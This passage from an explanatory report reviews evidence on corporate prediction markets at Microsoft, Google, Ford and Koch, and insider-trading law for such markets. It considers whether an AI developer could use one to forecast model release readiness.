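Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005) contains notes on an earlier talk by Proebsting, apparently about the same market. According to the notes, the low price made people wonder whether managers would cut features to meet the deadline. The price then fluctuated because the contract didn't say what would happen if the product changed significantly. A trader who was sure the full product would be late could still lose if a reduced version shipped in November and counted under the contract.

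Accounts differ on how this ended. Inkling Markets (2006), whose blog discussed the same talk as McCullagh, wrote that the warning allowed the team to "cut features to make the date" and that nobody was fired. The claim about making the date is hard to reconcile with the product's release in February, since it was due in November, unless the team had agreed on a new date in the meantime. Inkling's account is the more flattering, and the company sells market software.

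If Inkling is right, the market was useful even though its forecast would score badly. A price of 2.3% for something that then happens gives a squared error of 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1. Traders who expect managers to respond to a warning should also be less willing to push the price down. A contract on whether the team would ship a fixed list of features by the date would have separated finishing the planned work on time from meeting the date by cutting features.

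### Why managers did not keep the markets

The director's reaction was fairly typical. Proebsting said in 2005 that middle managers, unlike senior ones, had resisted the markets because the markets tended to expose their failings. By November 2007 Microsoft had run about a dozen markets on schedules, in six product groups. Proebsting's colleague Berg (2007), who ran later markets, calls their results "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so" in the slides *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*. But some markets had undermined managers, one had been stopped early, and the first groups to try them had not made them part of their work.

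Berg admits that there was too little data to score the forecasts properly and often no official forecast to compare them with. His evidence is that the date with the highest price was usually right, and that when it was wrong, the right date was usually next to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with six possible dates a random guess would be right or one date off 44% of the time. Being exactly right more than half the time would be much harder, but Berg doesn't give a count.

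His explanation of the resistance is more convincing, partly because he had no reason to advertise it. Good project managers see a schedule as something they control, and they dislike a forecast that treats it as an outside event. All the traders see the price at once, so a manager may have to answer questions about a delay before having a plan. Nobody cares about the market when a project is on time or has time for it when the project is late. Wolfers told King that "everyone jumps off a sinking ship", and managers also worried that a forecast of lateness would make a project late.

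Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, called schedules a "big win" for the markets and asked why there was so little interest. One of his answers is that bosses like software managers who promise early dates, because it makes them seem capable. These managers can explain the delay later, but a market price from the first week makes the explanation harder to accept. Hanson also suggested more mundane reasons, such as that better forecasts weren't worth the time they took, and proposed comparing cases to see which reasons mattered. HP's experience supports the idea that the forecasts weren't worth the time, while Microsoft's supports the idea that bosses reward optimistic dates.

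### From a ship date to release readiness

An AI developer could easily end up in the same position as Microsoft's director. The people who test a model may know that it won't meet the company's safety conditions by the planned release date, while the official plan is still based on the assumption that it will. Microsoft's traders needed only a few minutes and $50 each to reveal such a gap. They could bet against the schedule without writing a report or contradicting the scheduler in a meeting.

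But Microsoft's question was easier to settle than whether an AI model is ready for release. By the end of February, everyone would know which contract had won, barring a dispute over missing features. Readiness is a judgement, often made by the managers whose optimism the market is supposed to check. A company can release a model on time when it isn't ready, and three months without problems wouldn't prove that it had been. If the company holds the model back, nobody finds out whether the release would have gone badly.

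The dispute over features would also be more serious at an AI developer. When a software team running late drops a feature, its users notice. An AI developer running late could weaken one of its safety conditions, and a contract on whether the model "meets the conditions" would then pay out as if the model had become safer. Traders who expected this would buy Yes, raising the price just when managers most needed a warning.

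## Accuracy and optimism at Google, Ford and Firm X

The markets at HP, Siemens and Microsoft covered too few questions to show reliably how accurate internal markets are. The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), covers 1,764 questions, on which employees of Google, Ford and a company it calls Firm X made more than 92,000 trades. It found that prices beat experts' forecasts at all three companies, but that Google's prices were too optimistic. A draft with the same title (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals, paper and spandex.

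Bo Cowgill helped create Google's markets as an employee before he became an economist, and Eric Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist at Google in 2008. They chose the three companies partly because these companies' markets were among the largest they knew of, so the study leaves out markets that never attracted many traders.

### Who could trade, and on what

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
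| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Prizes | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift cards | None, but Koch publicised the best traders |
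| Mechanism | Employees traded with each other | Hanson's market maker | Hanson's market maker |

Most of Google's serious questions were about its quarterly goals, such as launching chat inside Gmail by the end of the quarter or reaching a certain number of users. The markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide goals, but some projects were too confidential for a market open to everyone. Each quarter, Google gave traders new play money, called Goobles, and converted their final balances into raffle tickets. The prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader.

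*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), an earlier paper by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz on Google alone, adds that a third of the questions were for fun, such as how well critics would review a Star Wars film. Trading on fun and serious questions rose and fell together, so the fun questions may have helped keep people interested. One employee's trading program took part in about half of the trades, so the number of trades exaggerates how many opinions went into the prices.

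Ford asked employees to predict weekly sales of each of six models, using contracts whose payout rose with the number sold. It also asked them whether proposed features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Focus groups are small and expensive, and Ford wanted employees' predictions as additional evidence.

Koch asked mainly about the outside world, including unemployment, elections and the price of spandex in China. Its traders made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. The manager who started the markets also hoped to make colleagues less overconfident. He complained that they tended to say something would or wouldn't happen and failed to "think probabilistically".

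### How the markets compared with experts

Ford already employed experts to forecast weekly sales, and their official forecasts came out 11 days before the week they covered. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each one with the market's forecast from just before its release. Few of the traders could see the official forecasts, so traders weren't simply copying them.

Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare, so the study used the judgements of experts who had helped to write the questions. At Google, the expert was usually the product's manager. For a question about how many users Gmail would have, the manager divided the possible answers into ranges that seemed equally likely. If there were five ranges, each was given a 20% chance. Koch's experts did the same, or chose a single number that the result seemed equally likely to fall above or below. The study compared these judgements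 with prices from the first day of trading.

| Company | Expert forecast | Questions | Reduction in mean squared error | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Official sales forecast | 78 | 26% | 10% |
| Google | Ranges for demand | 52 | 27% | 0.004% |
| Koch | Ranges for economic figures | 185 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Koch | Single threshold for economic figures | 296 | 9% | 0.2% |

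The published article's headline figure, a reduction of "as much as" 25% in mean squared error, is the result for Ford. Like the Brier score, this measure squares each miss, so the improvement looks larger than it would in ordinary units. If Ford's experts typically missed by 1,000 vehicles, the market would typically have missed by about 860, an improvement of 14%.

Ford's experts were the hardest for the market to beat, but the evidence from Ford is also the weakest. The 78 forecasts cover only 13 weeks, and an event such as a change in petrol prices could throw off the forecasts for all six models at once. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the best combination of the market and expert forecasts gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so the expert must have known something the market had missed.

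The results for Google and Koch are very unlikely to be luck, but the markets had an easier task. Traders could see the experts' ranges and only had to improve on them, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz admit that these experts may have put less effort into choosing ranges than Ford's put into forecasting sales. The Google comparison also covers only demand for products, so it doesn't show whether the market beat managers at predicting if a project would finish on time, which is closer to what an AI developer would want to know about release readiness.

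### Where the prices were wrong

Prices at Google were roughly calibrated overall, but there were some large errors within that average. Cowgill and colleagues ranked the possible answers to each question by how good they would be for Google, leaving out questions where this was unclear. The table compares the average price of each answer with how often it turned out to be right, weighting every trade equally.

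| Type of question | Answer | Average price | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Better for Google | 46% | 20% |
| Two answers | Worse for Google | 56% | 79% |
| Five answers | Best for Google | 24% | 27% |
| Five answers | Second best | 27% | 25% |
| Five answers | Middle | 30% | 18% |
| Five answers | Second worst | 21% | 18% |
| Five answers | Worst for Google | 16% | 24% |

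Across all these questions, the most favourable outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Nearly all of this optimism bias came from questions with two answers, such as whether a team would meet a deadline. Google advised staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. Traders paid 46% for the better outcome, which was below that rate but still too high.

The optimistic bias was largest where employees had most control over the result. In the later draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz put it at 24 points for finishing projects on time, 9 for product quality and 4 for demand, though the last two could be due to chance. Traders were 11 points too pessimistic about outside news, such as what a competitor would do.

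A run of unforeseeable bad luck seems unlikely to explain the optimism bias at Google. The company's share price more than tripled over the period, as Cowgill and colleagues point out, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was greatest.

Traders were also reluctant to bet against an answer. To do so at Google, they had to buy a full set of contracts, one for each answer, and sell those they thought overpriced. Many apparently preferred just to buy. The average contract cost 1.5 points more than it paid out. The offers to buy every answer to a question added up to more than 100% on 1,747 occasions, as prices had at HP, while the offers to sell added up to less than 100% only 495 times. These gaps typically lasted about two minutes.

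On questions with five answers, traders overpriced the middle one by about 12 points. They underpriced the best and worst answers, although the gap for either one alone could be chance. The study offers little evidence about whether a market would underestimate the risk of a disaster. The expert had thought each "extreme" answer at Google about 20% likely, whereas many questions about serious incidents might concern events with a 1% chance.

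Ford's markets on new features were the least accurate. Prices were 11 points too high on average, and features with only mixed support among employees seemed never to reach the required level of interest. Cowgill and Zitzewitz called this optimism in the draft, but the abstract of the 2015 article mentions an optimism bias only at Google. Every optimistic bet at Ford meant buying a contract, so the high prices could also reflect a reluctance to sell. Ford's sales markets were much more accurate and showed at most mild optimism.

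Koch's markets had almost no bias. Although Koch's owners are well-known supporters of the Republican Party, the traders underestimated Republican success, mainly in the 2010 elections, so they were evidently not betting on what the owners wanted. But election results don't reflect on anyone's work at Koch. The contrast with forecasts of Google's deadlines fits the suspicion raised by Xanadu's two markets, that staff forecast outside events better than their own projects. Koch's traders were also hand-picked and had far more practice, so the subject of the forecasts may not explain the whole difference.

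### Flattery or sincere optimism

Google's employees may have bet on meeting deadlines because they expected to meet them, or because they wanted their projects to look good. An AI developer would need to know which, because training might correct sincere optimism but would do little about bets meant to impress.

The size of the bias on matters employees control is what one would expect from flattery. For further evidence, Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined who made the optimistic bets. A project's members and their friends together made about 10% of the trades on it. The friends were more likely than other traders to bet on a good result. The members were too, but the difference could be due to chance.

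Other evidence points towards sincere optimism. Cowgill and colleagues found that after Google's shares rose by 2% in a day, good outcomes were about 4.4 points more overpriced than usual, and the effect wore off after a day. A rise in the share price doesn't give anyone a new reason to flatter a manager, so employees were probably in a better mood. But this explains only the daily changes in the bias, and flattery could still have caused the part that was always there.

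New employees were also more optimistic than others. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that most had come straight from university and may not have realised that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. This is plausible, but new employees may also be especially keen to please. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that deliberate distortion, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all played a part, and their data can't show how much each contributed.

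The effect of the share price could be a problem for an AI developer whose staff own equity. Staff might bet most optimistically on the next model just after a successful launch, when managers may also feel confident and most need a second opinion.

### People who sit together trade alike

Cowgill and colleagues used the exact locations of many Google employees' desks to study how opinions spread. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make the same bets. If a colleague ten feet away had already bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be the buyer than the seller in a trade on it. A five-foot wall made no difference, but people on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

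Google moved its American employees about every 90 days, so the researchers could test whether neighbours bet alike because they influenced each other or because Google had seated like-minded people together. Employees' bets resembled those of people they sat with now or had sat with three months earlier, but bore little resemblance to those of people they would sit with three months later. This suggests that sitting together changed what people believed.

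Working relationships also mattered, though less than the distance between desks. Friendship had no clear effect. Two people who shared a native language other than English also tended to bet alike. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions had little to do with the traders' main work. People may therefore have discussed them only when it took no effort.

A price can therefore reflect fewer independent opinions than there are traders. HP's researchers tried to solve this problem for small groups whose members had all read the same report. If 30 members of a safety team work in one room and all buy the same contract, managers should give those trades less weight than if the 30 worked in different offices.

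### How experienced traders reduced the errors

According to the draft, Google's and Ford's prices improved because traders learned from experience and because those who did badly tended to leave. Google traders who had made high profits in the past were more likely to bet against good outcomes, and they went on to make high profits again. Those who had traded more were better at avoiding overpriced favourites and more willing to sell, but they were about as optimistic as anyone else. In Ford's sales markets, past trading and past profits were both associated with higher profits later.

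Only 36% of Google's traders came back the following quarter. Successful traders were more likely to return, both at Google and in Ford's sales markets. At Koch, where nearly everyone kept trading, past profits made no difference to who stayed.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that Google's optimism bias fell from about 21 points at the start to zero by the end, assuming that it changed steadily. In the earlier paper, Cowgill and colleagues estimate the bias separately for each year, at 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. The 2007 figure is based on only 44 questions and is compatible with anything from no bias to one as large as in 2005. Prices probably improved, but it is less certain that the optimism bias disappeared.

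More trading on a single question didn't reduce optimism either. The first few trades on a typical question at Google showed almost no optimism, but by the hundredth trade good outcomes were overpriced by about 16 points. Fewer than a third of the questions attracted that many trades, so these may have been the ones people were most excited about.

Google's traders found out within three months whether they had been right, and they had 25 to 30 new questions each quarter. Serious incidents at an AI developer should be much rarer. A market limited to them might run for years before anyone could tell skilled traders from lucky ones. Adding questions about more frequent events, such as the results of routine model tests, would give traders practice, but it is unknown whether learning to predict test results would also make them better at predicting incidents.

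### Who would correct the price of a secret project

At Google, many well-informed people outside each project helped correct the price. Programmers tended to bet against overpriced contracts and made higher profits than other staff. They knew enough about software to doubt a deadline, and most had no stake in the project.

An AI developer might not be able to let such people trade. If only 40 employees know about an unreleased model, they may be the same 40 whose work the market is meant to assess. Google avoided this problem by leaving its most secret projects out of the market. The study therefore shows how well open markets predicted less secret goals, but an AI developer's most important safety questions could well be secret. Koch's market shows that a small group can produce accurate prices, but its questions were about public events.

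The personal risks were also low. A Google employee who bet that Gmail would miss its user target was unlikely to end anyone's career, whereas someone at an AI developer who bets that a model will fail its safety tests might delay a release on which the company's revenue and her own shares depend. Google's traders were willing to be honest about many things when the reward was raffle tickets, but nobody has shown that they would have been as honest with more to lose.

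### What managers did with the prices

One story from Google suggests that executives sometimes took notice of the market's forecasts. For six quarters in a row, Google had failed to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive to lead an important new area. Market prices had implied that the goal had very little chance of being met. At a company-wide meeting, another senior executive admitted that the betting had been "extremely harsh" and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" among the staff. The executive then said that management had looked into the problem and changed its plans, including the type of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire the next quarter.

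Traders bet honestly on a failure at the top of the company, and the executive took it well in public. But the executives were responsible for that failure, and few of the traders can have been. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals would have a market, to measure whether markets improved results. Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to work, so the story is only anecdotal evidence.

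When managers act on a market's price, they can also hurt the traders who set it. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, posted by mfro, argued that anyone who had bet against the hire lost their stake when the executives finally acted. Another commenter added that informed traders would then avoid such questions. Only bets on the last quarter lost this way. Google designed its questions to settle by the end of each quarter, so those who had doubted the hire in earlier quarters had already collected their winnings. An AI developer could protect its traders in the same way, with contracts that end before managers can respond.

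In 2011, Ford announced that trading in its features market had led it to leave a bicycle carrier and the built-in vacuum cleaner out of future models. The market's optimism may not have mattered much for this decision, because if traders usually overrate features, a low price is a fairly good reason to leave one out.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it predicted problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle, which they could not name. They suggest that executives may prefer vague measures of performance when they expect to do badly, may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to hear of it, or may think that optimistic employees work harder. Another motive they suggest is that a price predicting the failure of an important product could cause legal trouble over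 inside information.

The blog Marginal Revolution reported the published study under the headline *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*. According to Information Transfer Economics' *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015), Hanson objected in the comments that the claim depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued the markets.

Hanson argues that a forecasting tool hasn't worked if nobody wants to keep it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz would probably mostly agree. They expect company markets to forecast well once traders have enough experience, but think it matters more whether managers will like what happens when everyone can see the forecasts. But a market can close for reasons other than being unwelcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Google's market wound down because the people who founded it left and nobody really knew what to do with it.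 Google started another in 2020.

Koch's markets had been running for more than five years when Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote their 2013 draft, and were still open. A senior manager had wanted them from the start, and the forecasts helped Koch plan for oil prices and interest rates without embarrassing its staff. A market on whether a new AI model is safe to release would be much more useful to its developer than one on the price of oil, but managers would also have more reasons to close it.

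## Google's second market and the law on inside information

Google opened a second internal prediction market in 2020, one of the few documented at a company that also develops advanced AI. Thousands of employees took part, but executives seem to have made little use of their forecasts. Executives did not need answers to many of the questions, and the law on inside information makes it hardest to ask the most valuable ones.

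### How the second market works

Dan Schwarz, then a software engineer at Google, created the company's second market, Gleangen. It covered COVID-19, engineering milestones and technology trends. By December 2021 over 10,000 employees had made more than 175,000 predictions, according to Schwarz and Taylor's *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (2021). About seven times as many people had taken part as had traded in the first market.

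Employees don't need to know how to trade. They can click to predict that a probability should be higher or lower than the current consensus, or enter their own range and their confidence in it. The software turns each prediction into offers to buy and sell, with the probability as the price and the confidence as the quantity. Suppose one employee thinks a project has a 30% to 40% chance of finishing by June. The software offers to buy at 30 and sell at 40 for her. If a colleague answers 50% to 60%, he is willing to pay up to 50, so the software can match him with her offer to sell at 40. He gains 60 points per contract if the project finishes on time and loses 40 if it doesn't.

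Gleangen has no built-in market maker of the kind Ford and Koch used, so a prediction doesn't affect anyone's score until somebody disagrees with it. Schwarz and Taylor suggest that machine-learning systems could fill this role. Successful forecasters win badges, a place on a leaderboard and influence, since they can put more confidence behind later predictions.

Anyone at Google can propose a question. Astral Codex Ten reports that most people are terrible at writing questions with a clear resolution, so moderators check every question and rewrite it if necessary. Schwarz and Taylor advise starting with short deadlines, such as next quarter's figures instead of next year's, so that people learn sooner from their mistakes.

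Schwarz added entertaining questions to attract participants, as Google had done in 2005. In the Hacker News discussion that mfro started, a commenter who seems to have worked at Google wrote that successful traders earned "clout & notoriety" and little else. The commenter said that only "a few handfuls" of people were keen and that most use was casual. Many questions were about internal matters, such as whether Google would retire a product by a certain date.

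### What 200 questions show about its accuracy

Schwarz and Taylor published a calibration graph for the first 200 questions that asked for a probability. They took forecasts from five points between six months and one week before the answer was known, grouped them into bands such as 10% to 20%, and compared each band with how often the events happened. They call the market "fairly accurate" but give no figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the market's line departed from perfect calibration, but it was unclear whether the forecasts were too confident or not confident enough.

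A graph of this kind cannot show much. If the 200 questions were spread evenly over ten bands, each band would hold 20. If every event in a band had a 50% chance, from 6 to 14 of the 20 (30% to 70%) could easily happen. Measuring the same questions at five times doesn't add new outcomes. Schwarz and Taylor also had a reason to present the results favourably, since their article invites companies to build similar markets on Google's cloud service.

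An AI developer would learn more from a separate calibration graph for each subject. Google's first market was too optimistic about finishing projects on time and too pessimistic about outside news. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single graph, so the second market could have the same optimism bias and still look well calibrated. Schwarz and Taylor also don't compare the second market's forecasts with those of experts.

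The market was apparently still open in 2026, when Schwarz called it Google's "current internal prediction market" in an essay for Asterisk. But Collier says in *Behind the scenes*, an interview about the essay, that Schwarz left Google in 2022, so he may not know how many people still use the market. If it is still running, it has outlasted its founder's departure, unlike the first market.

### Why executives made little use of it

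The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2021 had seen no evidence that executives gave the market much attention when making decisions. Its most popular use was working out when staff would have to return to the office. A few people also consulted it about their own careers.

Schwarz later blamed the choice of questions. In a 2024 essay, quoted by commenters in a thread that mfro started, he recalls asking whether Google would build a large language model into Gmail by spring 2023 and how many parameters the next version of LaMDA, an early Google model, would have. Executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would add one to Outlook and how big OpenAI's next GPT model would be.

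He concluded that forecasts about a company's own progress require "understanding the moral mazes that managers face", while forecasts about competitors have "almost none of these problems". If the market predicts that a rival will be late, no manager at the company has to explain the delay. Employees usually can't change what a rival does, and their executives can't make the forecast wrong by responding to it.

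One commenter replied that competitors' staff often know each other, so a trader could arrange the result with a friend at the other company. A more ordinary danger is that the friend passes on a secret. The company would then be collecting a competitor's confidential information through its market, which could lead to a different kind of legal trouble.

Without such leaks, employees know much less about a rival's products than about their own. They may be good at interpreting public clues, but so are many outsiders. Schwarz's proposal therefore avoids most of the office politics but gives up much of the private knowledge that made an internal market attractive. Such a market cannot show an AI developer's managers whether their own model is safe, but it could still help if they want to cut safety tests short because they think a rival is about to release a model. If staff put the chance of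 a release that month at 15%, the managers would have less reason to hurry.

### Why company markets rarely last

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies abandon prediction markets than they are about the reasons. They put the most weight on the explanation that running a market takes more work than it seems to be worth. Someone has to maintain the software, write questions that matter to a decision, and rule on disputed outcomes. The traders' time also costs money. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, that question costs the company between $1,000 and $40,000. They estimate that Google's earlier market cost about $1.5 million in wages, though they think the true figure could be anywhere from $50,000 to $15 million.

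The benefits are harder to see. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a company might not notice even a 20% improvement in its decisions, and might then drop the market after a trial. A company may also need the will to carry out a decision more than it needs another forecast. If everyone already knows that a project is late, they can't learn how to catch up from a market price of 5% for finishing on time.

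Having few traders and few questions makes both problems worse. Overconfident traders can do well for some time before they lose their points, and a company may not ask enough questions to expose them. Markets can also cause social problems. Somebody loses every bet, and colleagues who have bet against a project may start hoping that it fails. Employees who are bad with numbers may see the prizes as another reward for those who are good with them.

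Yagudin and colleagues also doubt that small prizes will persuade anyone to reveal what they are afraid to tell a manager. They concede that an anonymous market might, though it would mean more work for the company. They have some interest in the conclusion, because they belong to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that sells its own forecasts and lists them among the alternatives. But the histories of the markets at HP and Microsoft support much of what they say, as does that of Google's market, which was popular but had little influence.

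### More money, but not always better forecasts

Supporters of prediction markets long hoped that larger markets would be both more accurate and more useful. By 2026 this could be tested on Polymarket and Kalshi, public betting sites where people trade billions of dollars' worth of contracts each month. For Asterisk, Schwarz examined about 194,000 of their markets, most of them from January 2024 to March 2026. He discarded subjects he thought could never be useful, such as sports, and used AI tools to classify the rest. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had been settled.

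Schwarz measured the markets' accuracy 90, 30 and 7 days before they settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Schwarz suggests that the busiest markets may attract people who find a subject entertaining but know little about it, or that a few people may be betting thousands of dollars each. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025, but not after that.

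Most company markets run for a quarter or less, so his results give little reason to expect that more trading alone would improve them. His results also fit what happened in Google's first market, where good outcomes became more overpriced as trading on a question continued. Neither finding shows what would happen if a company recruited more people who knew the answer.

Schwarz also looked for people who used the prices to make decisions. He found the clearest demand for markets that track known risks, such as wars, which had attracted $3.8 billion in trading. Newspapers quote their prices, and energy traders and shipping companies can act on them. But he found that these markets monitored known risks and didn't detect new ones, because a story usually has to be well known before many people bet on it. That is a drawback for an AI developer, which would most want to hear about a danger that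 only a few testers have noticed.

Markets on dull questions did badly even when the questions were important. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, but trading averaged only $8,000 per market. Traders in one market put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level at 3%. A week later the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level. No hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted the forecasts. A company could pay its staff to trade on equally dull questions about safety tests, but it would still need managers who wanted the forecasts.

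Schwarz told Collier that even the best forecasters are not much better than chance on questions about the future of AI. A developer's staff should do better at predicting how a model they have built will perform on a test next month, but perhaps not at predicting how the public will misuse it a year later.

Schwarz, who runs a company that sells AI forecasting, now doubts that public markets are worth their costs, because people can increasingly get good forecasts by asking an AI system. The technology has advanced quickly. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But an AI forecaster inside a company could read only the documents it was given, so it would miss the doubts that engineers had kept to themselves, which an internal market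 is supposed to collect.

### Varian's objection

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave a different reason why companies make so little use of these markets. In an interview that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said that the things Google most wanted probabilities for were too sensitive to ask about in its first market. A small group planning to buy another company might want to know the chance that the deal will go through, but "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". It was hard to find questions that interested the company without revealing anything important about its finances.

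American law generally forbids people with important unpublished information from inside a company to trade its shares. Hanson explains that the law makes an exception for people who committed to the trade before they learned the information. When 20 people know about a deal, the company can keep a list of them and watch their trades. If it lets all its staff bet on the deal and the price reaches 80%, they all learn that the deal is likely. It could let only the 20 bet, but the market would be thin and the company would learn little that they couldn't have told each other in a meeting.

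The same could happen with a safety question. Suppose staff can bet on whether their company will withdraw its newest model by the end of June, and the price rises overnight from 3% to 30%. An employee who sees this has learned something investors would want to know, even if she has read no incident report. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the importance of a possible event depends on its probability and its size. If a withdrawal would cut the company's value by a fifth, raising its probability by 27 percentage points would lower the company's expected value by about 5%.

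She might then have to avoid selling her shares until the news was public. This applies even if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, because the federal rule against securities fraud also covers private shares, which employees of AI developers sometimes sell to investors. Using play money doesn't avoid the problem, since employees can learn just as much from a price in points as from one in dollars.

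A company could hide the price from traders. Hanson mentions such designs as an answer to managers who dislike how widely a market spreads information. Employees would submit forecasts separately and only a few executives would see the combined result, much as in a survey. But traders who can't see the price can't look for mistakes in it to correct.

Hanson would prefer the law to let each company set its own rules on insider trading, but he thinks this is politically impossible. His main alternative is a law that lets well-informed people trade shares if they announce each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour. Ordinary investors could then see that an insider was selling before they agreed to buy. He also suggests adding a contract on the company's share price to the internal market and publishing the contract's price continuously. This would show investors what the staff's forecasts implied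 for the shares without revealing the secrets behind them.

These proposals might protect investors, but an AI developer would have other reasons to object to the last one. Competitors, journalists and hackers would learn from a sudden fall in the published price that something was wrong, before the company had found out what it was.

### Staff who bet outside the company

When Hanson wrote in 2007, the main worry was that employees would trade shares, but they can now bet directly on their employer's secrets. On 27 May 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, who had worked for Google since 2014, according to Fortune (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used confidential data to bet on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Between October and December 2025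 he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and swaps, sued him the same day. The agency alleges that he knew what would be on Google's annual list of popular searches for 2025 and traded at least 23 contracts about it, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Sues Google Employee Over Alleged Insider Trading on Polymarket*. It wants him to repay the money and wants a court to ban him from trading, FX News Group's *CFTC charges Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket* reports.

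The prosecutors describe everything in their complaint as an allegation. In September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's headline, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), sums up his defence. He faces up to 10 years in prison on the commodities charge and up to 20 each for wire fraud and money laundering.

According to Analytics Insight's *Crypto News Today*, Google said that he had found the data he allegedly used with a tool open to all employees. Prosecutors say the tool carried a banner reading "Google Confidential". Google put him on leave and said that betting with confidential information broke its policy. If thousands of staff can see an internal market's odds that a new model will ship by June, any of them could place a similar bet outside the company. Schwarz counted dozens of public markets about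 AI, with $25 million in trading, on questions such as which company would have the best model on a certain date.

An internal market also competes with these sites for its best-informed traders. Google offers them a badge, while the AlphaRaccoon account allegedly made more than a million dollars in under two months. Most employees won't risk prison for money, but the few who would are better off keeping their information out of the internal market so that nobody else learns it before they bet.

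OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for insider trading on prediction markets. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the Spagnuolo case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, and concludes that the authorities' theory covers corporate secrets as well as government ones. DWT's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Another Insider Trading Case Involving Prediction Markets* (2026) advises companies in every industry to address such bets in their policies. An AI developer that runs its own market would need to tell staff plainly that they may trade on inside information only in that market.

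### Play money, cash and swaps

The CFTC's power to police these bets depends partly on whether they are swaps. Federal law defines swaps broadly, including contracts that pay out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". With few exceptions, ordinary people may trade swaps only on a registered exchange. If a contract isn't a swap, a state may be able to treat it as gambling.

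Courts disagree about which prediction-market contracts count as swaps, and federal enforcement depends on the answer, as Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* explains. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the site Novig were not swaps and refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against them, according to Tupikova's *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026).

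The same issue has come up in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke had helped plan the operation, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet was insider trading* (Fisher, 2026). Prosecutors argue that contracts on the capture "are inherently economic", according to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026). The trial was due to open in December with the issue still undecided, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026).

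These cases concern public markets, but they matter to a company that wants its staff to bet their own money. The questions most useful to such a company, such as whether a product will ship or a model will cause an expensive incident, have obvious commercial consequences, so bets on them would fit the definition of a swap better than bets on a football result do. If a court decided that the company's bets weren't swaps, state gambling law might apply instead.

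Companies have usually avoided both problems by not taking their employees' money. In most American states, an activity counts as gambling only if people pay to take part, the result depends on chance, and there is a prize. A market that uses free points does not meet the first condition. Hanson writes that markets with real money can also avoid gambling law and other regulation if the company provides all the stakes, as HP did. The Siemens market, where employees seem to have deposited some of their own money, would be harder to defend in the United States today.

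Even a market funded by the company carries some legal doubt, because a cash payment that depends on a commercial event still looks somewhat like a swap. Yagudin and colleagues note that in 2008 a group of economists, including four Nobel laureates, thought the law unclear enough to ask for special protection for prediction markets. Google's plan to open its first market to the public failed because of the law and politics of online gambling, according to Stafforini's AI-generated summary of Schwarz's 2024 essay. For an AI developer, free points and modest prizes are legally the safest choice, though they give staff less reason to reveal anything that could hurt them.

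### When a price becomes evidence

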